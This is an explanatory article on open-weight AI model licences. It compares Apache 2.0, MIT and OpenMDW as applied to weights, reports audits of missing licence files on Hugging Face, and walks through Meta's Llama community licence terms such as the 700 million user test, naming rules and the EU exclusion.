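# Open-weight model licences: permissive terms, community licences and gated downloads

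## What is released with an open-weight model, and what a licence on it does

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights the public can download. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learned in training. A large language model has billions of them, stored in files, and anyone who has the files can run the model on their own hardware. Users of a service such as ChatGPT instead send text to the company's computers and do not get a copy of the model.

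The term "open-weight" refers only to access to the model's files. The licence, in which the owner of a work permits others to use it and sets conditions, determines what a downloader may do with them. Some models have ordinary open-source software licences that allow almost any use, including resale. Others have terms written by the developer, which may cap the size of the user's business, forbid certain uses or ban commercial use altogether. Many models have no licence.

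Most of the sharing happens on Hugging Face, a company whose website, the Hub, hosts models and datasets. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, call it the primary global platform for open-weight models. It held more than 3 million public models at the end of November 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's report on the company's autumn survey, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

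### What a repository holds

Each model on the Hub has a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change. A forum reply in *Best Practices for Sharing and Documenting Models on the Hugging Face Hub* lists the usual contents as a README, a LICENSE file, configuration and tokenizer files, the main weights and a small example script. The configuration file records the shape of the network (how many layers, how wide), which the software needs to load the weights. The tokenizer files define how to split text into the numbered pieces the model works on. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends storing weights in the safetensors format because it is safer and faster than Python's older pickle format. Loading a pickle file can run code hidden inside it.

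The README is also the model card, the page a visitor sees first. It begins with a short block of metadata where the uploader enters the task, languages, training datasets, base model and licence. The licence label is the code entered for the licence, such as `apache-2.0`. Search filters and most surveys use this label, but the permission and its conditions are only in the licence text, a legal document that belongs in the LICENSE file.

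Uploaders can leave out either. The card is optional, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*. If a licence has no code on the site, Hugging Face's *Licenses* asks uploaders to enter `other`, name the licence and add its text as a file. For *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) ran a licence scanner over the files of 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. Only 4.2 per cent included the full licence text, and 3.2 per cent had both the text and a copyright notice. Every model in the sample had a declared training dataset and at least one GitHub project that used it, so the rates for other models could be higher or lower.

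Some developers also publish an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses, and make it part of the licence by a link. Gabriel Toscano of Duke University, whose talk appears in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, gave the DeepSeek and Grok licences as examples and warned that a linked policy can change after the download. (The Open Source Initiative is the nonprofit that maintains the Open Source Definition, the ten criteria for open-source software licences.)

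The repository usually lacks the training data and training code needed to make the model again. Longpre and colleagues had annotators examine 2,875 of the most downloaded models, and found that those with disclosed and available training data received 79.3 per cent of downloads in the years to 2022 but 39.8 per cent in 2025. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that 7.1 per cent of models across the whole Hub declare their training data in the metadata. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen prominent releases and found none with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Some releases are fuller, and the report's introduction mentions a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code together.

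A licence covers only the parts of a release that the owner chose to put under it. A release can include architecture, weights, software, configuration, documentation, evaluation materials and training data, according to *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (Cross, 2026), a post on the blog of OpenMDW, a licence written for models. The post also notes that traditional software licences grew up mainly around source code. A developer can put the example code under one licence and the weights under another, so the licence named on a model's page may apply to some of the files but not to the weights.

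### Permission by default, and permission by licence

Copyright gives the author of a protected work the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it as soon as they create it, without registration or a printed notice. Everyone else needs permission or a legal exception, such as fair use in the United States. Putting the work on a public website does not grant that permission.

Anyone can therefore download a model with no licence, but on a strict reading only its author may use, change or pass it on. Jewitt and colleagues extend this reading to models with a permissive label but no licence text, because reuse may fall outside the licence, which leaves ordinary copyright in force. A court might still infer some permission from the label, or from the fact that the uploader made the repository public, presumably expecting people to download it. But nobody can tell in advance how far that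 permission would extend, so a company that means to ship a product cannot rely on it. Lawyers also disagree over whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training program set the numbers. If it does not, the default prohibition on reuse would not apply.

That doubt is one reason to distinguish a licence from a contract. A licence, in the strict sense, is the owner's permission, on stated conditions, to do something that would otherwise infringe copyright. The user promises nothing. A user who breaks a condition loses the permission, and the owner can then sue for infringement. A contract is an exchange of promises that binds the people who agreed to it, whether or not any copyright exists. Someone who breaks it owes a remedy, usually money for the loss.

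Suppose a developer releases a model on condition that every copy carries a notice, and also has each downloader promise not to use it for surveillance. A downloader passes the files to a friend, who strips the notice and builds a surveillance tool. If copyright covers the weights, the friend needed permission to copy them, and copying without the notice is infringement. The surveillance promise is harder to enforce against the friend, who never made it. The developer could instead have made the ban a condition of the licence, which would then apply to anyone who copies the files, but only to the extent that copyright protects the weights. Most licences written by developers themselves try to work as both a copyright licence and a contract. They grant permission subject to conditions, and they include a clause that treats using the files as agreement to the terms. The law on these points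 differs between countries.

Jewitt and colleagues point out that courts have treated the terms of open-source software licences as enforceable copyright conditions, and they expect the same to hold when a model is distributed as a component of an application. They consider the law on training a model on somebody's dataset much less certain, because it depends on fair use, which American courts decide case by case.

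### The acts that may need permission

Gupta (2025), in *Demystifying Hugging Face Licenses*, tells researchers that a licence can determine whether they may publish a derivative, whether they can commercialise the work later and what they owe the original creators. These consequences depend on how the licence treats five separate acts.

*Running* the model means copying the weights to a disk and then into memory. Almost every licence allows this for at least some users, and any restrictions depend on who the user is and what they use the model for.

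*Modifying* covers further training on new data, merging two models, and quantising (storing the weights at lower precision to shrink the files). The result is a derivative model, and its maker needs permission to create it and separate permission to publish it.

*Redistributing* means handing the weights to someone else, by uploading a copy or shipping them inside an app or device. The duties in permissive licences mostly apply when someone redistributes the weights, and they include passing on the licence text and notices.

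A company *hosts* a model when it runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. Customers receive the model's answers but not its weights, so a host has few obligations under a licence whose duties depend on distributing copies. Developers who want a licence to cover hosts need to include terms that apply to them, such as limits based on a product's number of users. Toscano describes a Qwen licence, from the Chinese company Alibaba, that limits use in products with over 100 million active users.

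*Training on outputs*, also called distillation, means using the text that one model generates to teach another. Someone doing this may never have the first model's weights, and it is doubtful that the first model's developer owns anything in the text, so a ban on the practice relies heavily on contract. xAI's licence for Grok 2 nonetheless forbids using the model's outputs to train other general-purpose models.

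### Four kinds of terms, and the gate

A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, allows all of these acts for any purpose, as long as the user keeps the notices. A community licence is written by the developer and allows broad use, including commercial use, with conditions such as a user limit, naming rules or banned uses. Meta's Llama licences are the best-known examples. A responsible AI licence, or RAIL, allows free reuse but bans a list of harmful uses, and anyone who passes the model on must impose the same bans. A non-commercial licence allows research or private use, and businesses must negotiate separate terms.

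A model's family name and release date don't reliably show which of these applies. Google's Gemma models used to come under Google's own terms, which still have a code on the Hub's list, but *One Offset, Many Models* (2026), an audit of small decision models, records Gemma-4-E4B as Apache 2.0 on 19 November 2026. The release index in Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists K2-Horizon under Apache 2.0 and GLM-5.3 under the GLM-5.3 License, both dated 4 September 2026.

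A model's licence doesn't determine who can download its files. On the Hub, the owner can turn on a gate, which requires users to log in, share contact details and request access before downloading. The gate is a repository setting, off by default, and is independent of the licence listed in the model card. Hugging Face's *Gated models* includes sample metadata that combines the MIT licence with an active gate. Restrictive licences without a gate are probably more common. Among the models that Longpre and colleagues annotated, licences with an acceptable use policy accounted for 9.7 per cent of downloads in 2025 and gated models for about 3.6 per cent, so a good part of the downloads under those licences must have been ungated. The absence of a gate doesn't indicate what a licence allows.

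### How common each kind is

The widest count is *License Distribution on Hugging Face*, by RedMonk, an analyst firm that studies software developers. The firm collected licence information on about 2.9 million models around April 2026. Almost 70 per cent had no licence. Among the rest, Apache 2.0 was the most common, with about two and a half times as many models as MIT, followed by the OpenRAIL family of responsible AI licences. More than two thirds of the licensed models had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. An older count, in the *Quick Guide to Popular AI Licenses* from the software security company Mend, found that about 35 per cent of models were licensed, roughly 60 per cent of those under open-source terms. If the two counts are comparable, uploaders have not become more likely to choose a licence, but those who do are slightly more likely to pick an open-source one.

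RedMonk acknowledges that its scan accepted licence labels as given, so a model built on Llama and labelled Apache counts as Apache, even though its uploader had no right to offer it on those terms. Some Kimi and Mistral projects use a "Modified MIT License" whose changes make it neither MIT nor open source. The scan correctly put most of these under "other", but RedMonk cannot rule out that some were misclassified.

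A bigger difficulty is that hardly anyone uses most models on the Hub. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese report on Hugging Face's summer survey, 85.6 per cent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 per cent of repositories took 99.2 per cent of all downloads. A count of repositories gives an abandoned student project the same weight as DeepSeek-R1. Three other counts started from narrower samples. Toscano searched for models tagged "open" or "open source". Longpre and colleagues weighted models by downloads. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, started with GitHub projects that load a model, traced the models and their datasets, and counted the licences of all three together.

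| Count | What it covered | No licence | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk | About 2.9 million models, around April 2026 | Almost 70% | Apache 2.0, about 2.5 times MIT |
| Open Source Initiative (Toscano) | About 20,000 models tagged "open", 2025 | Nearly 60% | Apache 2.0 about 23%, then MIT |
| Wang and colleagues | 12,180 GitHub projects, 3,988 models, 708 datasets, 2025 | 35.4% | MIT 26.5%, Apache 2.0 22.2% |
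| Longpre and colleagues | 2,875 top models, weighted by downloads, 2025 | 31.2% | Open use 55.1%, use policy 9.7% |

The unlicensed share falls by more than half between the first row and the last. MIT leads in Wang and colleagues' count because most of their items are code projects, where MIT is popular. Large models from established laboratories are a different population again. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体, in *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), cites Hugging Face's summer survey as finding that over 80 per cent of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive terms.

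A developer who picks a well-known model from a well-known laboratory will usually find a licence on it, often a permissive one. The 31.2 per cent in the last row matters more, because it describes what people actually download. Who uploads the models may explain part of that figure. Wang and colleagues found 902 missing licences among individual developers and 339 among companies, though companies more often wrote their own restrictive terms. Individuals also do much of the repackaging that lets a laboratory's release run on a laptop, and the repackaged copy may lack the original's licence.

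## Reading a permissive licence: Apache 2.0, MIT and OpenMDW applied to weights

Apache 2.0 and MIT are the licences people see most often when downloading models from the Hub. The Apache Software Foundation approved version 2.0 of its licence in 2004, and the MIT text dates from the 1980s. Both were written for software, so some of their terms need interpretation when applied to model weights.

### Apache 2.0, section by section

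*The Apache License, Version 2.0*, from the Apache Software Foundation, defines the "Work" in Section 1 as a work of authorship made available under the licence, in "Source" or "Object" form. Source is the preferred form for making changes, and Object is the result of a mechanical transformation, such as compiled code. People who fine-tune a model usually start from the full-precision weights, so those are plausibly Source form. A quantised copy is plausibly Object form, because a program makes it from those weights. Some people would call the training data and code the real source of a model, but Apache 2.0 doesn't oblige anyone to supply source.

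Section 2 of Apache 2.0 gives copyright permission to copy, change, sublicense and distribute the work, worldwide and without charge. The permission is irrevocable, so people who received weights under Apache 2.0 keep their rights even if the developer later changes the licence label on those weights or puts restrictive terms on its next model.

Section 3 of Apache 2.0 deals with patents. A patent gives its owner control over an invention, such as a method of compressing a model, and copyright permission doesn't include permission to use the patent. Without section 3, a company could let everyone copy its weights and then sue them for using a patented method that the model relies on. Each contributor (the developer, and anyone whose work the developer accepted into the release) therefore licenses the patents that its own contribution would necessarily infringe. If a laboratory patents a way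 of routing text between parts of a network and releases a model that relies on it, anyone may run that model. Section 3 doesn't license the method to someone who uses it to train a new model from scratch, and it doesn't cover patents that outsiders own.

Under Apache 2.0, if a user sues anyone, including another user, alleging that the model infringes a patent, the user's patent licence ends on the day they file. A counterclaim has the same effect. The user keeps the copyright licence.

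Section 4 contains nearly all of the duties, and they apply only to someone who hands the weights to others. That person must

- give recipients a copy of the licence;
- put prominent notices on any files they changed, stating that they changed them;
- keep the copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices found in the Source form;
- pass on the attribution notices in the NOTICE file, if the release has one.

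A redistributor who meets Apache 2.0's conditions may license the modified model as a whole on different terms, so a company can fine-tune an Apache model and sell the result under a proprietary licence.

Under section 5 of Apache 2.0, anyone who submits a change to the project licenses it on the same terms unless they state otherwise. Section 6 grants no trademark rights except to describe where the work came from. A company that ships Gemma-4-E4B can state that its product runs on Gemma, but the licence gives it no right to call the product "Gemma Assistant". Sections 7 and 8 disclaim warranties, including any promise that the work infringes nobody's rights, and limit the contributors' liability. Section 9 lets a redistributor sell support or a warranty, but only on its own behalf.

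Apache 2.0 has no clause on how a user accepts it. Nobody has to sign or click anything, but a user who distributes copies needs the licence's permission and must meet its conditions.

### MIT and its silence on patents

The MIT licence consists of a grant, one condition and a disclaimer. Anyone who obtains a copy of "the Software" may use, change, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell it. Every copy, or substantial portion of one, must carry the copyright notice and the permission text. The licence has no NOTICE file rule and does not require users to mark changes.

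The MIT licence never mentions patents. On a generous reading, the right to "use" and "sell" covers them, since those are words of patent law, and an owner who invites the public to use something cannot fairly sue people for accepting. Courts call this an implied licence. But the outcome depends on the facts and the country, and the implied permission may not extend to a modified model or to patents that a contributor holds. MIT also lacks a termination clause like Apache's, so a user who files a patent suit keeps every right under the licence. Apache 2.0 gives the user more certainty when a model comes from a company with many patents, but the difference hardly matters when it comes from a university group with none.

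Because the MIT licence is so short, people edit it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, changed it slightly around 2002 and kept calling it MIT. Stenberg (2026), in *OSI approved the curl license*, recalls that SPDX, a project that assigns standard identifiers to licences, later gave his version its own identifier. He advises others against such editing. His changes were harmless, but some "Modified MIT" licences on models add conditions for large businesses, so a reader has to check the whole text against the standard one.

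### What neither licence settles

A licensor can only give permission for rights that it holds. If passages from a novel can be recovered from a model's weights, releasing the weights under Apache 2.0 or MIT doesn't supply the novelist's permission. Jewitt and colleagues contrast two American rulings from 2025 on whether fair use covers training. One court rejected the defence for Ross Intelligence, whose product arguably competed with Thomson Reuters, and another accepted it for Meta on the evidence before it. Apache 2.0 and MIT both disclaim any warranty against infringement, so a company that ships a model bears the risk of infringement itself unless it buys protection elsewhere.

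Neither Apache 2.0 nor MIT mentions outputs. A model's answers normally contain no part of the weights, so the notice duties don't apply to them, and neither licence forbids training another model on them. The licences also don't assure users that a given answer is free of other people's copyrighted material.

Weights may not be the kind of work these licences cover. Apache 2.0 applies to a "work of authorship" and MIT to software and its documentation, and weights fit neither description neatly. This is unlikely to hurt a user of the weights, because a developer who put an MIT licence on a repository of weights would struggle to convince a court that the permission left them out. Even if copyright doesn't protect weights, Apache's patent licence could still be useful. A release may also include a dataset, which in the European Union can attract a separate database right that neither licence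 names. LF AI & Data, a Linux Foundation group, recommends different kinds of licence for different parts of a release, with Creative Commons licences for reports and model cards.

### OpenMDW, a licence written for models

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, wrote OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) to remove these doubts. It worked with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others, according to *Why We Built the OpenMDW License*, on Hugging Face's site. Version 1.0 appeared in 2025 and version 1.1 in May 2026. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), the Foundation's submission of version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative, reproduces the text, which is slightly longer than a page.

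OpenMDW covers "Model Materials", meaning one or more models, including their architecture and parameters, and any data, documentation and software the provider supplies under the same agreement. Users may deal in these materials without restriction under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. Anyone who distributes the materials must keep the agreement and any applicable notices of copyright and origin. Unlike Apache 2.0, OpenMDW does not require distributors to reproduce a NOTICE file or mark changes. It places no restrictions on outputs. Users accept the terms by exercising the rights.

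| | Apache 2.0 | MIT | OpenMDW-1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A work of authorship, in source or object form | Software and its documentation | Models and related data, documents and software |
| Patents | Express licence | No mention | Express licence |
| Kept in every copy | Licence, notices, contents of NOTICE | Copyright notice and licence | Licence and notices |
| Notice of changes | Required | Not required | Not required |
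| Lawsuit that ends rights | Patent suit over the work ends the patent licence | None | Patent or copyright suit over the materials ends all rights |
| Outputs | No mention | No mention | No restrictions |

OpenMDW doesn't grant rights that belong to other people either. Dolan gives the example of a developer who includes somebody else's MIT component in an OpenMDW release. The component stays under MIT, and users get their rights in it directly from its owner.

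The one substantive change in OpenMDW-1.1 is that a user who sues over copyright in the model now loses the licence. Version 1.0 already did this for patent suits. If a publisher uses an OpenMDW-1.1 model in its editing software and then sues the developer, arguing that the weights contain copies of its books, it can still seek every remedy but loses its right to use the model. Under Apache 2.0 or MIT it would keep that right.

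Dolan defends the change by analogy with patents, arguing that a user shouldn't rely on a licence to the weights while claiming in court that nobody may lawfully distribute them. In 2004 the likely attack on released software was a patent claim, but a model's developer is more likely to face a copyright claim. The clause doesn't apply to a suit the user brings in response to being sued, or to a claim that only a particular output infringes. Meta's Llama licences and NVIDIA's own Nemotron licence also end the user's rights if the user brings a claim about outputs.

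The clause met resistance in the Open Source Initiative's review. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat and a former member of the Initiative's board, doubted that it was a routine extension of patent clauses. Fontana (2026), in *For Approval*, adds that the Initiative can reject a licence that fails to ensure software freedom even if it breaks no specific criterion. In the same thread, Kevin Fleming pointed out that a recipient can check a copyright claim by inspecting source code but not by inspecting weights. An author may therefore have to sue to find out whether a claim is good, which makes the clause harsher than it looks. The clause burdens users who also own works that a developer may have trained on. A media company therefore has reason to prefer Apache 2.0, but the difference won't matter to most other businesses.

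A second objection is to a paragraph that makes the user "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials. Chestek (2026), in *For Approval*, reads this as a possible duty. Nobody could clear the rights in undisclosed training data, so a developer facing a lawsuit could end a customer's licence for failing to do it. Dolan replies that the paragraph only allocates risk, and that section 7 of Apache 2.0 has similar wording. His reading is more natural, but the developer that issued the model would have a motive to argue otherwise, and the Linux Foundation's view doesn't bind that developer.

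The review was still open on 29 August 2026. Chestek proposed that the Initiative consider version 1.0 instead and return to the copyright clause once the law on training is more settled.

NVIDIA is the largest user of OpenMDW. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the company would adopt version 1.1 for future releases in its Nemotron, Cosmos, Isaac GR00T and Ising families. Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, was released under it. Earlier Nemotron models did not switch automatically, so users need to check the licence of the particular release. The start-up Arcee AI instead moved its whole existing Trinity family to version 1.1, including the quantised versions (Atkins 2026). In a census at the end of August, Cross found 48 release groups from 12 publishers under either version of OpenMDW. NVIDIA accounted for 30 of them, and the rest included Poolside's Laguna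 2.1 coding models. OpenMDW is clearly still a small licence, though the census isn't comparable with the repository counts for Apache 2.0 because it left out other people's copies of the original releases.

### Shipping an Apache model in a product

If a company fine-tunes an Apache 2.0 model, quantises it and puts it inside a phone app, each customer receives a copy of the weights, so section 4 of the licence applies.

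1. Save the LICENSE, NOTICE and README files from the model's repository, with the date and the exact revision of the weights. If the LICENSE file and the label disagree, find out why before going further.
2. Include the full Apache 2.0 text in the app, for example on a screen of open-source licences. A web link alone doesn't give the customer a copy.
3. Reproduce the model's copyright and attribution notices, and the attribution notices from NOTICE if there is such a file.
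4. State that the company changed the weights. One sentence will do, such as "Example Ltd fine-tuned and quantised these weights." Weight files are not made for reading, so put the sentence in a text file beside them as well as on the licence screen.
5. Mention the developer's name only to describe the model's origin.

Verizon's attribution file for its Gizmo Android app is typical. It numbers the components, gives the notice for each, and refers to the full Apache text further down.

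Apache 2.0 doesn't require the company to publish its fine-tuned weights, training data, prompts or app code, or to pay the developer or report the product to it. Other laws may require some disclosure. If the model runs on the company's own servers instead, none of the section 4 duties apply. For an MIT or OpenMDW model, the company can leave out the statement of changes.

### How often the files are there

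The procedure assumes that the developer supplied a licence file and notices to pass on. The permissive-washing audit of February 2026 tested that assumption. Jewitt and colleagues started with the 1.92 million models on the Hub in August 2025 and kept those with at least one "like", plus the models they were built on. They traced training datasets through the metadata, then searched GitHub for Python code that loads each model, excluding projects with no stars. This left 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, covering 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

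In 28,724 chains, all three links had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD (another short permissive licence) label. The researchers scanned the files of those items with ScanCode, which compares text with a library of known licences, and counted a licence as present if at least 90 per cent of its text matched.

| Item | Number | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
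| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

95.8 per cent of the models lacked the licence text that their label refers to. Even the well-known embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 907 applications in the sample load, had an Apache label but no full text. Among 462 datasets and models from the fifteen verified organisations with the most followers, seven had both the text and a notice. Flaws in the search can't explain this, because when the researchers checked their method against complete scans of 364 model repositories, it missed the licence information entirely in only eight. They suspect that platform conventions influence whether developers include the text, because developers on GitHub expect a LICENSE file in the main folder, while the Hub takes the licence as a line of metadata.

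A second test checked whether notices were passed on downstream. The few models that had both the licence text and a notice formed 2,104 pairs with applications that load them. The application repeated the model's notice in 121 of those pairs, or 5.75 per cent. Among pairs of a dataset and a model trained on it, the model repeated the dataset's notice in 16 of 58.

Code that loads a model from the Hub normally downloads the weights when the program runs, so the GitHub project may contain no copy of them and need no notice. Some applications surely do ship the weights, in an installer or a container image, and those must include the notice. The audit selected projects by the loading call and didn't separate the two groups, so its 5.75 per cent figure can't be read as a rate of violation. The figure does show that a company which takes code from GitHub can't expect to find the model's notice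 there.

### Whether a missing text puts reuse outside the licence

Jewitt and colleagues tentatively infer that it may, and add that they are not lawyers. They treat as one two situations that deserve different answers.

The inference is sound in the first situation, where the developer supplied the text and a redistributor dropped it. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), which the audit cites, a company took files from a free model-railway program and removed the author's name and the licence notices. The US appeals court treated the licence's terms as conditions enforceable under copyright law.

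In the second case, which covers most of the models in the audit, the developer never supplied the text, and the argument is much weaker. The conditions bind people who receive the work, so an owner doesn't break its own licence by leaving out a file. It only has to have given permission, and choosing `apache-2.0` for a public repository is good evidence that it did. American law requires a signed document to transfer a copyright, but not to give non-exclusive permission to use a work. If an owner sued people for relying on its label, they would have an obvious defence. The label also names a standard text, so the extent of the permission is far clearer than for a model with no licence.

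The Apache Software Foundation itself licenses work by short statements. According to its guidance page, *Apache License, Version 2.0*, all its packages are implicitly under the licence unless it states otherwise. The notice it recommends for individual files gives a web address for the terms and names the copyright owner, which a label doesn't. The Foundation also asks developers to include the whole licence in their work.

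If a model is missing the Apache licence text, a redistributor can add a copy, because the text is the same for everyone. A missing MIT text is harder to replace because it begins with a copyright line that only the owner can fill in with confidence. A redistributor can add the standard text, name the uploader as the apparent owner and keep a dated copy of the model's page, but asking the owner to add the file is safer.

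The metadata label is weaker evidence of a model's licence when something contradicts it. Cross reports that the metadata for OpenSeek-Small-v1, from the Chinese institute BAAI, at times named another licence while the LICENSE file contained OpenMDW-1.0. The file should normally prevail in such cases because it contains the actual terms. Users also can't rely on the label if the uploader had no right to license the model.

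## Reading a community licence: user limits, naming rules, territory and output clauses

Unlike Apache 2.0, which has the same wording on every model, community licences differ between developers and often between versions of the same model, so the terms of an earlier release may not apply to the next. Meta's Llama licences are the best place to start because other developers have borrowed from them, including Tencent and Stability AI, whose licences, discussed below, share whole clauses with Meta's.

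### What Meta permits

The Llama 4 Community License took effect on 5 April 2025. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), the Hub page for the smaller of the two Llama 4 models, gives the full text. A person accepts the licence by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model. An engineer who accepts for an employer binds the employer, on the assumption that the engineer has the authority to do so.

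Section 1(a) lets the licensee use, copy, distribute and modify the model and make derivative works from it, worldwide and without charge. It covers Meta's intellectual property in the materials, so it should include patents even though it doesn't name them. The grant is narrower than Apache 2.0's because it isn't irrevocable and doesn't include a right to sublicense. A company that passes on Llama 4 therefore can't grant the recipient rights itself. It provides a copy of the agreement, and the recipient accepts Meta's terms by using the files.

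Under section 5(b), licensees own the modifications they make, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. A firm that fine-tunes Llama 4 therefore owns what it added but still needs Meta's licence to run the result.

### The 700 million user test

Section 2 withholds the licence from very large companies. A company applies the test in four steps.

1. Take the release date of the version, which for Llama 4 is 5 April 2025.
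2. Go back to the calendar month before it, March 2025.
3. Count the monthly active users in that month of all products and services made available by or for the company or its affiliates.
4. If the count is above 700 million, the company has no rights under the agreement until Meta expressly grants them, which Meta may refuse to do at its sole discretion.

The user limit is tested against one month only. A company that had 300 million users in March 2025 and passes 700 million in 2027 keeps its Llama 4 licence, and a start-up founded after the release can never fail the test for that version. A company that was over the limit in March 2025 still has to ask Meta for a licence, even if it has since shrunk. Each new version has its own test month. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has the same clause, tied to its release date of 25 September 2024.

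The Llama 4 licence applies its limit of 700 million monthly users "on the Llama 4 version release date", so a company that grows past the limit later keeps its right to a model already built into its products. Fortune (2023) reported the clause correctly when it first appeared in the Llama 2 licence, giving June 2023 as the month that counted. Later summaries often miss that the date is fixed. TechTarget describes 700 million monthly users as a limit past which a company needs a commercial licence, and the blog veda.ng (2026), which compared licences in August 2026, applies the test to "last calendar month".

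Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* defines monthly active users as people who access or use "your (and your affiliates') products and services", such as users of an internet service or monthly customers of software or hardware devices. A phone maker therefore counts its phones' owners. The wording also suggests that a company should add its affiliates' users to its own. But neither the licence nor the FAQ defines an affiliate or explains whether someone who uses two of the group's products counts once or twice.

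The user limit doesn't apply to a company that receives Llama as part of an integrated end-user product. A retailer with 800 million customers could buy a helpdesk product with Llama 4 inside it without asking Meta, but would need Meta's permission to download the weights and build the same helpdesk itself.

Fortune called the clause a move to lock out rivals. But Meta has made exceptions, since its FAQ lists Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure among the hosts of Llama models, and both parent companies had far more than 700 million users.

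### Names and notices

Different acts bring different duties under section 1(b) of the Llama 4 licence.

- Anyone who distributes copies of the weights or documentation must include a text file called "Notice" containing Meta's one-line copyright statement.
- Anyone who distributes Llama 4, or offers a product or service that contains it, must supply a copy of the agreement and prominently display "Built with Llama" on a related website, interface, blog post, about page or document.
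- Anyone who uses Llama 4 or its outputs to create or improve another AI model, and then releases that model, must begin the model's name with "Llama".

The display rule applies to companies that offer services using the model on their own servers, as well as to those that distribute copies. Apache 2.0 places no notice duties on companies that only offer such services. A company that uses Llama 4 only among its own staff has released nothing, so it doesn't have to display or rename anything.

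Meta's FAQ gives examples of what "prominently" means. A developer meets the rule if its about page announces a new tool and mentions "Built with Llama" in the first few sentences, or if a blog post has the phrase in its title or opening. A four-page article that mentions it on the last page or in a footnote doesn't qualify. Under the FAQ, a link to the agreement beside the product is also enough, whereas the licence requires a copy. A company that ships weights to customers should include the full text anyway, because the FAQ isn't part of the agreement.

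In the FAQ's example of the naming rule, a developer uses Llama 3.1-405B to generate a synthetic dataset and then trains its own model on it. The developer must begin the model's name with "Llama" but doesn't have to display "Built with Llama", because the new model may contain no part of Llama. Someone who fine-tunes a copy of Llama must do both, because the resulting model contains Llama.

The Llama naming rule sets no minimum amount of Llama output. As worded, it requires a laboratory that mixes a thousand Llama-written examples into a training set of ten million to begin its model's name with "Llama". Outsiders could not easily detect this use, and a small laboratory might well take the risk. A company that expects an audit or a sale would do better to keep Llama outputs out of its training data, or to generate synthetic examples with a permissively licensed model.

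The rule also reverses the usual trademark position, in which a licence such as Apache 2.0 gives nobody the right to name a product after the model. Meta's licence requires use of the name, but permits it only to meet that requirement and within Meta's brand guidelines. Any goodwill the name earns belongs to Meta.

### Training other models on outputs

Meta's Llama 2 licence forbade using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", except Llama 2 and its derivatives, and Meta kept the ban for Llama 3. In 2024, Meta replaced the ban with the naming rule in the Llama 3.1 licence, and the licences for Llama 3.2 and 4 keep that change. The Llama 4 model card lists synthetic data generation and distillation among the uses the licence allows.

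| Version | Training other models on outputs | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Banned for other large language models | None would lift the ban |
| Llama 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 4 | Allowed | A released model's name begins with "Llama" |

The change didn't apply to older models. If a team has 50,000 answers generated by Llama 3 and 50,000 by Llama 3.3, it can train a new language model on the second batch if it follows the naming rule, but the Llama 3 licence still forbids training on the first. Any team that stores synthetic data should therefore record which version generated it. The veda.ng comparison also wrongly attributes the old ban to Llama 4.

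According to Meta's FAQ, the old ban covers using Llama 2 and 3 outputs to train any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise", but the licences mention only large language models. A team that used Llama 3 to label emails for training a small spam filter would therefore comply with the licence but not with the FAQ. The licence text should prevail, but a cautious user would get Meta's view in writing.

### How the licence ends

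Under section 6, Meta may end the agreement if the licensee breaches any of its terms, and the licensee must then delete the model and stop using it. The section gives no grace period for fixing a breach. A company that forgot to display "Built with Llama" could in theory lose the right to use a model its product depends on.

Section 5(c) ends the licence automatically if the licensee sues anyone on the ground that Llama 4 or its outputs infringe the licensee's rights. It also requires the licensee to indemnify Meta, meaning to cover its losses, against third-party claims that arise from the licensee's use or distribution of the model. If an answer harms a licensee's customer and the customer sues Meta, the licensee may have to pay, even if it followed every rule. Apache 2.0 requires an indemnity only from a redistributor that offers its own warranty.

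California law governs the agreement, and only California courts can hear disputes about it. A firm in São Paulo that disagrees with Meta about the user count would have to go to court there.

### Multimodal models and the European Union

The licence grants its rights "worldwide", but Section 1(b) makes Meta's use policy part of the agreement, and that policy excludes some users in the European Union. Below its list of banned uses, the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) withholds the rights in any multimodal Llama 4 model from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies whose principal place of business is there. A multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text. Both Llama 4 models are multimodal, so the exclusion covers the whole family, even for someone who would use it only with text. Llama 3.2 also had small text-only models, which stayed open to Europeans.

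The exclusion depends on where the licensee is based. The United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland are outside the European Union, so companies based there keep their rights. End users of a product that contains the model are exempt wherever they live. Meta explains how the exclusion applies to the cases in between.

- Someone who lives in the EU and works directly for a company outside it may use the models for that work, but not for personal projects.
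- A company based outside the EU may have developers in its EU office work with the models.
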